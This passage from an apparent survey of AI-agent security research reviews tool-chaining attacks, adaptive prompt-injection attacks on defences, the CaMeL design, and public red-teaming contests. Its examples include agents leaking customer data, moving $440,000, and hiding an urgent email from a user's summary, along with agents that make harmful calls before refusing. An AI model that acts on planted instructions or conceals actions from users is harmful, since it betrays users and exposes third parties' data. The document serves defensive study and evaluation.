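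They compared this with their own method, X-AgentRed, which maps where one tool needs another's output, then follows these links to find long paths that might end in harm. The table gives the percentage of each model's 250 scenarios that ended in harm. The last column uses the same runs as the column before it.

| Target | STAC, both judges agree | X-AgentRed, both judges agree | X-AgentRed, either judge |
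|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0 | 19.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.6 | 18.0 | 33.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 12.4 | 31.6 | 60.8 |
| Average | 10.5 | 19.2 | 43.1 |

In one of the successful X-AgentRed cases, a user asks the agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a closing summary to the billing team. The planned path has 12 steps across four services. The agent collects the customer's contact details, purchases, refunds and internal support notes, then posts them to the billing channel, which an outside debt-collection company can also read. This exposes the customer's data even though the user didn't ask for that and the agent needed each lookup for the task.

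The fall from 91.2% to 10.5% does not measure how much safer models have become, because the test changed along with the models. The newer agents had to take every step themselves, in a different environment. The standard of success was also stricter: two judge models both had to find that real harm occurred, that its cause was plausible and that every request from the user was harmless.

Counting a scenario if either judge accepted it would have raised X-AgentRed's average from 19.2% to 43.1%. If the STAC rate had risen by the same factor, it would have been about 24%, still far below 91.2%. So the judging rule probably explains only part of the fall, and the experiment can't show how much of the rest came from better models and how much from the missing head start.

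The judges may also have favoured models from their own companies. Claude Opus 5 found harm in 46.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol found it in only 23.6% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly harsher on Claude Opus 4.8, finding harm in 19.6% of its runs, compared with 16.4% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 was harsher on the other two targets. Four targets are too few to establish a bias, but the pattern is a good reason to require both judges to agree.

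The judges found evidence of harm in the first turn in 1.1% of scenarios, compared with 19.2% over the full run. A test that stopped after the first request would have missed almost all of these cases. But the later requests adapted to what the agent had done, so the difference reflects both harm that builds up over a sequence and the effect of repeated attempts.

Jung and colleagues found that harm did not consistently rise with the planned length of the path, and suggest that a longer path gives safety checks more chances to intervene. The larger benefit of their method may be that it covers more tools. X-AgentRed's chains used 41.5% of the available tools on average, compared with 13.9% for STAC's. A language model that invents chains from memory seems to return to familiar combinations, and its success rate gives no information about the tools it never tries. Each configuration had only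 one run, so small differences between models mean little.

### Text attacks and chains against the same models

None of this shows whether a model that resists persuasion is also safe from chains. Finding out requires testing the same models against both, which *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did as part of a benchmark with 644 cases in 28 environments. In intent hijacking, a malicious user tries over several turns to talk the agent into the whole harmful task. In tool chaining, which builds on STAC, the user splits the task into calls that look harmless. The researchers repeated both attacks with Llama Guard, a model that screens for adversarial prompts. All figures are percentages of cases in which the attacker fully succeeded.

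| Target | Hijacking | Hijacking with Llama Guard | Chaining | Chaining with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 73.3 | 96.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 90.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 71.0 | 94.1 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 55.4 | 94.6 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 46.4 | 95.9 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2 | 24.7 | 73.3 | 46.7 |

Chaining succeeded more often than hijacking against every model, and the gap was among the widest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted persuasion. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that teaches models to recognise a harmful task but not its harmless-looking parts. A safety reminder in the agent's instructions cut the success rate of hijacking against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 6.9%, but that of chaining only to 57.9%.

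The comparison was uneven, though, because the attacker had up to 20 turns for chaining and only 7 for hijacking. Against Qwen-3, a successful chain took 8.5 turns on average, so a limit of 7 would have cut many of these chains short. Chaining needs more turns because the attacker asks for one call at a time, but each extra turn also gives the attacker another chance to recover from a refusal. GPT-5.1 was again the planner, judge and target.

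Llama Guard cut the success rate of chaining against GPT-5.1 from 94.6% to 48.6%, but that of hijacking only from 59.8% to 55.4%. This doesn't fit well with the usual explanation that every request in a chain looks harmless, since a filter for adversarial prompts should then do little against chaining and more against hijacking. Perhaps many of the requests looked suspicious, or the filter blocked a lot of ordinary requests to use tools. Either way, a high success rate for chaining isn't proof that its individual steps were innocuous.

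Jiang and colleagues also tested third parties who spread an injection over several turns. The success rate against GPT-5.1 rose from 2.1% with AgentDojo's standard one-shot message to 21.5%, but it barely changed against Gemini 3 Flash, and the attack never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Saban's hand-written copies of techniques from four injection studies also failed on newer models, but such copies leave out any automated search the originals used.

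*TRACE* (Zeng, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to newer models inside two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. TRACE splits a harmful task into smaller ones. If the agent refuses or fails one of them, the attack resumes from that point and keeps the work already done. The researchers compared it with text jailbreaks, including X-Teaming, and with MD-Attack, a simpler way of splitting tasks. They tested the attacks on AdvCUA, a set of attacks on computer systems, and AgentHazard, a broader set of harmful tasks for agents. Some of the results follow, as percentages of tasks.

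| Attack | AdvCUA, Codex with GPT-5.5 | AdvCUA, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | AgentHazard, Codex with GPT-5.5 | AgentHazard, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo (text) | 0 | 8 | 41 | 37 |
| X-Teaming (text) | 4 | 15 | 48 | 40 |
| MD-Attack (splitting) | 27 | 15 | 62 | 72 |
| TRACE | 62 | 54 | 97 | 97 |

TRACE came first in all 12 combinations of task set, agent and model. The AdvCUA figures are all multiples of 1/26, so that set probably has just 26 tasks, each worth about four percentage points. Besides splitting tasks, TRACE persuades the agent to carry out steps it has refused, and it learns from earlier attacks, so its lead can't be attributed to the harmlessness of the steps.

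MD-Attack comes closer to testing splitting alone. On AgentHazard, it beat the better of the two text methods in all six pairings of agent and model, though the margin ranged from 1 to 32 points. On AdvCUA, with Claude Code running Opus 4.8, it only tied with X-Teaming.

The gap between text attacks and chained ones therefore persists on models from the middle of 2026, though its size ranges from nothing to about 50 points. The measured success rate of chained attacks also varies widely between studies. In Jung and colleagues' comparison, TRACE succeeded 2.7% of the time on average and 0.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, compared with the 54% and 97% in the table. They used different tasks and their own implementation of TRACE, possibly of an earlier version, and they required every user request to be harmless, which TRACE does not. The two results are compatible because Zeng and colleagues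 measured how often a malicious user can get a harmful job done by any means, while Jung and colleagues measured how often harmless requests add up to harm.

### Goals that agents refuse when stated plainly

STAC's single request worked so often that it is hard to tell what the chain contributed. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem, because agents told directly to carry out its harmful goals almost never did so. The platform imitates more than 50 services, such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and has 3,876 attack tasks. Programs inspect the final state of the environment to decide whether an attack succeeded.

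Attacks designed by a red-teaming agent achieved results that plain requests couldn't. Their overall success rate ranged from 17.7% to 55.7% when the attacker was a third party, and from 26.9% to 59.6% when the attacker was the user. For third-party attacks, the rate was lowest against GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and highest against Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent software.

These rates depend on how Chen and colleagues selected the attacks. Their red-teaming agent had up to ten rounds to defeat an agent running GPT-5.1, and they replayed the successful attacks unchanged against the other agents. Leaving out goals that the search couldn't achieve raises the rates, while not adapting the attacks to the new targets lowers them. The results are best read as a measure of how well attacks that succeed on one agent transfer to others.

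Many of the attacks are also single injections, so DTap isn't purely a test of chains. Its most relevant result is that agents' vulnerability varied with the type of harm. In customer-management software, for example, agents were most vulnerable to harms such as data theft, where a series of calls resembles normal work, and least vulnerable to harms such as impersonation, where the output itself is objectionable. We would expect this pattern if safety training had concentrated on text.

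There is mixed evidence on whether combined injections are stronger. Chen and colleagues compared attacks hidden in tool descriptions alone with attacks that also planted text in the environment. The combination did better against six of the eight agents, by 0.7 to 15.5 points, and worse against the other two, by 24 and 35 points.

The agent software also affected how often attacks succeeded. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw cut the success rate of malicious users from 58.8% to 38.6%, and of third parties from 46.7% to 35.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell only from 80.5% to 78.5%. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out the harmful calls first and refused afterwards, which may explain part of the difference. This failure has no equivalent in a chatbot, and a judge that read only the final message would record it as a refusal.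 Chen and colleagues suspect that it happens because the software issues several calls at once, so the model can't consider the result of one before making the next.

### A vendor's demonstration

*Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, directly compares a generic prompt library with a test designed around an agent's tools. The agent was a financial assistant that the company built for its own research. It could check users' identities, look up balances, withdraw funds and run database queries. The company sells the testing product used in the demonstration, and the risk scores are its own.

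In the test with the library of standard attacks, the agent received a risk score of 11 out of 100, which counts as low. None of the attacks meant to elicit unsafe content worked. The second test used attacks designed around the agent's answers to questions about its tools, database and restrictions. The score rose to 71, which counts as high. In the most serious case, the agent changed the balances of 88 wallets and moved $440,000, and the company says it confirmed from its logs that the transactions took place. Another attack obtained three users' financial records.

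The generic scan did find weaknesses in the agent. It extracted the agent's standing instructions in every attempt, got the agent to reveal its tools in 51.9% of attempts, and succeeded with about 20% of its prompt injections. Those results might have worried an experienced tester whatever the overall score. The low rating partly reflects how the company weighted the results.

The agent was also an easy target. It ran users' database queries as written, had no limit on the rate of requests, and had a content filter that blocked only three keywords. In the wallet attack, the agent was told to ignore failed balance checks, so not every step looked harmless. The demonstration is an example of a text-based test missing harm done through tools, which is a simpler problem than harm spread over a sequence of calls.

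Unlike the first test, the second used knowledge of the tools and kept adapting its attacks. The wallet attack worked only on the fifth attempt. Palo Alto Networks attributes the higher score to both differences. Adapting the generic library's attacks just as persistently would have shown how much of the 60-point difference came from knowing the tools.

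## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Palo Alto Networks' second test scored higher partly because it kept revising its attacks. Revision matters even more when testing a defence, because attackers will look for something it doesn't stop. A developer who builds a defence against last year's attacks can replay them and report an attack success rate near zero, but that result gives little idea of how hard it is to find a new attack that works.

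### The precedent in image recognition

When testing a system, security specialists have long assumed that the attacker knows how it works. This principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883.

Machine-learning researchers had to relearn this when defending image models against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers regularly broke defences from the top conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. Adding a detector for altered images didn't solve the problem, because an attacker could fool the model and the detector together. Training on a fixed set of altered images failed too. Training worked when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned, but it protected only against the kinds of attack it used.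 R2D2 fits that pattern, since it resisted GCG far better than it resisted TAP.

Automated attacks on language models are slower and less dependable than those on image classifiers, where algorithms that need little compute find attacks more reliably than any person can. Skilled people often succeed against language models where software fails, so a serious test needs both automated and human attacks.

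### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the text around the model's task. Spotlighting marks off trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that its developers optimised against jailbreaks.
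- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering defences (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) put a separate classifier before or after the model.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel has a detector model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any of its tool calls.

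All four attacks worked by proposing a text, scoring the result and using the score to improve the next attempt. The first used gradients, as GCG does, and the second trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The third was a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per case. The fourth used human attackers in an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the team chose the attacks it expected to work best.

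The table shows the search attack's results on 80 AgentDojo cases. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard message, which never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini. All figures are percentages, and the search attack counts as successful on a case if any of its queries worked.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
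|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the two AgentDojo prompting defences by saying that attack success rose from as little as 1% under static attacks to above 95% under search. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack got past Spotlighting 28% of the time, so the defence showed little benefit even in the easy test. The contrast is cleaner for MetaSecAlign itself, where search raised attack success to 96% from the 2% its developers had reported on AgentDojo's static attacks.

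PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Search attacks still succeeded in 71% of cases, and the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will also block some attacks. GPT-5 Mini was harder to break than Gemini, both undefended and with every defence. Spotlighting seems to have lowered the success rate of search attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, though results varied a lot between runs.

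The remaining defences did no better on their own benchmarks. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and on all of them against Circuit Breakers. They also succeeded in every case against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker redirected the model from its assigned task to another, which it did with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

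MELON is the only defence the team attacked both with and without knowledge of how it works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without being told about MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of it, so persistence accounted for most of the attack's success. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants instead read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, DRIFT, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

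### People against the search attack

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes, and its participants used the same AgentDojo environments. The search attack succeeded on 69% of 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both it and the participants had tried, while the participants together succeeded on all 29.

This comparison favours the human attackers, because a combination counted as broken if any participant broke it. Up to several hundred people had tried, whereas search had one run of at most 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75%, and search beat the other two. The evidence therefore supports adding people to a test much more strongly than it supports the claim that a typical human attacker outperforms software.

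### Proof of failure, and what it costs

Nasr and colleagues rightly conclude from these results that one successful attack proves a defence can fail, but failed attacks, however many, show only that those attackers didn't get through with the budgets they had. The best outcome for a defence is that a determined tester will "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

A defence that can be broken may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard that was. By their standard, a defence that falls to a cluster of chips running for 24 hours isn't secure. But a company deciding whether to install one may care a great deal whether breaking it takes a minute or a day. MELON counts as broken, yet in the human contest it cut the share of submissions that succeeded on one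 task from 11.1% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode. If that rate held, an attacker would need about 250 tries on average instead of nine, and each failed try is a chance to get caught.

The budget objection doesn't hold for most of the 12 defences, though. When search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries with no defence and 14 with Spotlighting. The assumption about feedback was more generous, because search against filters had access to the filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't see. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) say that the attacker in *AutoPI*, another adaptive attack, knows the user's task and gets many attempts, so its success rates don't estimate the risk in ordinary use.

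Reporting the cost of a successful attack would answer much of the objection. *SecPO* (2026) does this for a defence based on training. On Qwen3.6-27B, the training cut adaptive attacks' success rates about tenfold. The attacks that still succeeded took 227 queries on average, up from 109, and cost $34.90 each, up from $5.92. That is a real improvement, but $35 is little compared with what an attacker could steal from a bank account.

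Nasr and colleagues raise a second objection themselves, that the 12 defences cannot meaningfully be ranked by their scores. They tested each defence on the benchmark that suited it, so "success" meant a harmful answer for Circuit Breakers, a set phrase for StruQ and a completed tool call for MetaSecAlign. Static and adaptive rates are also different kinds of measurement, since a fixed message has one chance per case and search has up to 800. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, attribute part of the difficulty to the lack of a common platform for testing defences against injections. Neither problem with comparison weakens the main finding, which requires only that each defence fail much more often than its developers had reported.

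### Stronger attackers

A defence's score also depends on who attacks it. By late 2026, fixed attacks rarely worked on the best models, so Google DeepMind researchers built a harder test to see whether the models were still vulnerable. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 attacking agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The attacker's goal was always a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring. To resist the attack, a model has to notice that the instruction didn't come from the user, since the action itself isn't harmful.

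The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, with Google's protections outside the model switched off.

| Target | Attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |

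The weaker attacker had a 0% success rate against Gemini 4 Argon, but a better attacker with twice as many tries reached 34%. The newer Gemini models are clearly harder to hijack than the older ones, but "robust against adaptive attacks" means little unless the developer also names the attacker and says how many tries it had.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a user of a finished product. A model that would log a stray blood pressure reading might still refuse to send money to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine harmless calls into something harmful, as in the chains of the previous section, though they didn't test this. In a smaller experiment on 80 AgentDojo cases, they left Google's outside protections on and used a different attacker, GLM-5.3, which hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in six cases within 25 queries. The experiments differ in too many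 ways to show how much the protections contributed.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers use automated attacks to train models as well as test them. They collect the injections that worked and retrain the agent to resist them, assuming that a larger collection gives better protection. A November 2026 study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm casts doubt on that assumption. Zorz (2026) describes the experiment in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, an article for the news site Help Net Security.

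The researchers ran two attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. Both tools train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer comes from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) and PISmith from *PISmith* (2026). By the usual measure, the share of tasks broken, PISmith did about twice as well as RL-Hammer, with 68.75% against 33.39%. PISmith also collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer collected 4,282.

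They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The larger collection, PISmith's, produced the weaker defence. Under the most successful method, attackers hijacked the copy trained on it in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

According to Zorz, the researchers blame this at least partly on repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it keeps using it. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such variants learns to resist a few tricks and may remain vulnerable to the rest. The question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 was also repetitive.

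A gap of eight tasks is weak evidence by itself, and the researchers had picked the 40 because simple attacks had already broken them on the untrained model. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the two collections came from different tools, so the experiment doesn't show that adding attacks to a given collection does harm. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result that comes closer to showing this. When researchers added machine-generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training, an unseen family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also refers to earlier work in which attacks became less varied as attacker and defender trained together.

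An attack success rate can't reveal this problem because it measures how often attacks succeed, not how many different weaknesses they find. Damianakis and Psounis describe a comparison in which a search that kept exploiting what worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct weaknesses, while one that kept exploring succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. They propose reporting the share of known techniques that worked at least once. This would be a useful second figure, though someone would have to keep the list of techniques up to date.

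The Waterloo group's remedy, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that revised their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

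### Restricting what untrusted data can do

All the defences so far try to stop the model from being fooled, or to notice when it has been. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, the lead author of *AgentDojo*, and others introduced in 2025, assumes that some model will be fooled and limits the consequences. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design and extend it. Applied to the earlier request to answer Maria's message and attach the budget, it would work roughly like this:

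1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never Maria's message. It writes a program that opens the message, checks the calendar, finds the latest budget and sends a reply to Maria.
2. The program runs. When it needs something from the message, such as the date of the meeting, a second model reads the text and returns the answer. This quarantined model has no tools.
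3. The software that runs the program records where every value came from. Before each tool call, it can check the values against a security policy, for example one that keeps private files from going to outsiders.

If the message contains an instruction to email a confidential file to a stranger, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can only return text. The program has no step that emails a stranger, and untrusted data can't add steps to the program, a property that Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity.

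Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of the 12 defences they tested because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. They also point out that defences like CaMeL suit only a limited set of tasks.

The property doesn't automatically survive when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send someone a summary of some job applications. The first agent fetched the data from a database containing an injection. The coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planning model treated those instructions as its user's and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. This happened even though every agent kept to its own plan. The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two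 or more agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The software rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. The tests used a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL.

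Several of the broken defences had also reported zero on a benchmark's stock attacks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.0% here even without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that as general robustness. Multi-CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it than this score, because its protection doesn't depend on how persuasive an injection is. The measurement mainly confirms that the program works as its designers intended.

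### The price, and the gaps in the guarantee

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. The agent commits to a plan before it reads anything. This provides the security, but it also caused most of the failures, because the agent can't add a step when a document turns out to call for one.

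Weak models lose more performance with CaMeL because they have to write the program. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL and similar defences on 15 open models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of episodes. Nakayama's alternative takes its rules from the tool descriptions. It allows an action that changes something only if the user's request states whom or what the action will affect. With this defence, no attack succeeded in 13,935 AgentDojo episodes, but the agents completed only 29.0% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 27.2% with CaMeL.

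Even a perfect implementation of control-flow integrity would leave some attacks possible. If the plan calls for one action when a report is favourable and another when it isn't, an attacker can choose the action by falsifying the report. An injection can also change the data that flows through a legitimate step, for instance by making the quarantined model put a false date or a private detail into the reply to Maria. CaMeL's security policies are meant to catch the dangerous cases, but somebody has to write them, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests with none switched on.

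CaMeL's current implementation can also miss some indirect dependencies between values, and so may treat tainted data as trusted. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only systems in which each agent receives instructions from a single parent, so it excludes agents that communicate as equals or share a memory.

The largest gap in defences that separate instructions from data is that they give no protection against instructions that come from the user. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains models to act only on text marked as an instruction. For a model with 3 billion parameters, this raised the share of indirect attacks resisted from 2.8% to 84.6%, but the trained models resisted only 32% to 37% of attacks by the user. CaMeL has the same limit by design. It would faithfully plan all three requests from the user with the patent application and the ZIP files, and the user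 would still lose the document.

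## Public competitions with human attackers

CaMeL's protection comes from its design. Most agents have no similar protection, so testers have to attack them to learn how secure they are. In a prize competition, members of the public carry out the attacks. The organiser sets up agents with mock tools, lists which harmful actions count as a successful attack, and pays people who get an agent to take one.

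Competitions add human inventiveness. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, human participants broke every case that both they and the search attack had tried. A crowd also tends to bring more kinds of attack than a single attacker model, and organisers can include new models, sometimes before their release. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI argues that competitions are particularly useful for testing models that have become robust to known static attacks.

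In a public competition, the participants, rather than the organiser, choose which model to attack, in which scenario and for how long. If attacks on one model succeed more often than attacks on another, the first model may be weaker, or it may have attracted more skilled attackers. Nobody can repeat a contest exactly either, since the participants will have learned from the first one.

The two largest contests on agents ran on the Arena, a platform owned by the Pittsburgh security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), so it has commercial ties to developers whose models it ranks. When the Arena opened in September 2024, the targets were mostly chatbots, and the most successful attacker was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive,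 Matt Fredrikson, recalls that attackers often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled attackers could usually break them within about a day.

### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes its 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent and a goal for the attacker. In one, participants had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14. In others, they tried to extract private data, make the agent adopt goals that conflicted with its rules, or get it to produce prohibited content.

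The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An AI judge gave the first verdict on each submission. If a participant appealed, experts from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or its US counterpart could review it.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. Claude models had the lowest attack success rates. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had had weeks of practice, which may have inflated its rate.

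Participants could attack directly as the user or plant instructions in data that the agent would read. Planted instructions had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For prohibited actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% for planted instructions and 4.2% for direct attacks. Participants chose their own route, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the wide gap is consistent with developers having trained their models mainly to resist hostile users.

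These percentages can't be shares of the 1.8 million attempts, because both are higher than 3.4%. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions, and a session could presumably contain several attempts. Their average over all categories is 12.7%. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the same challenge, the lead author gives another figure, one violation in 25 chats, or 4%.

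### From a contest to a benchmark

Zou and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Depending on the model, 15% to 50% worked again, according to the talk. Attacks that had beaten robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were the most likely to work on other models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A company that uses one model to check another therefore gets less protection than it would if the two failed independently.

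The team then built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the successful attacks. They filtered these with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each pairing of behaviour and model, which left 4,700 attacks. They ran these against 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. With one query per behaviour, agents broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models.

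These rates are much higher than the contest's because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. It measures how a model fares against an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks. The contest's 3.4% also counts all the failed attempts made while developing them. Zou and colleagues keep the benchmark private so that developers can't tune their models to it, and plan to update it from later contests. They found no consistent relationship between a model's robustness and its ability. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

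### An attack that the user doesn't notice

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, allowed attackers to use only planted instructions. It also made winning harder by requiring that the agent take the harmful action and leave any mention of it out of its closing message to the user.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If this works, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The harmful action is close to what the assistant is already doing, which makes it harder to spot than the money transfers to strangers in many simulated tests.

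| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Attack routes | User's messages and planted text | Planted text only |
| Must the agent hide the attack? | No | In nearly all scenarios |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
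| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar success rates are a coincidence of two different tests and do not mean that agents were equally secure in both.

Of the Arena's 41 scenarios, 18 gave the agent tools for work such as shopping or healthcare, 15 had it write code, and 8 had it operate a computer through screenshots. Four of the scenarios belonged to a trial wave, and the team left their results out of its rates.

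Two judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. The tool judge is a program that checks whether the agent took the target action, for example by comparing its tool calls with the expected one. The prompt judge is a language model that scores the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. One criterion is concealment, and another may be whether the agent gave the user a false explanation. Every score has to pass a threshold of 7, which the team chose from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune on this data. The prompt judge sees the conversation without the attacker's text, so an injection can't hijack the judge as well. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge.

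Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for a verdict. They submitted 67,634 of the 271,588 attempts. The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report the rate per attempt, which also counts the failures that participants didn't submit.

### How the 13 models did

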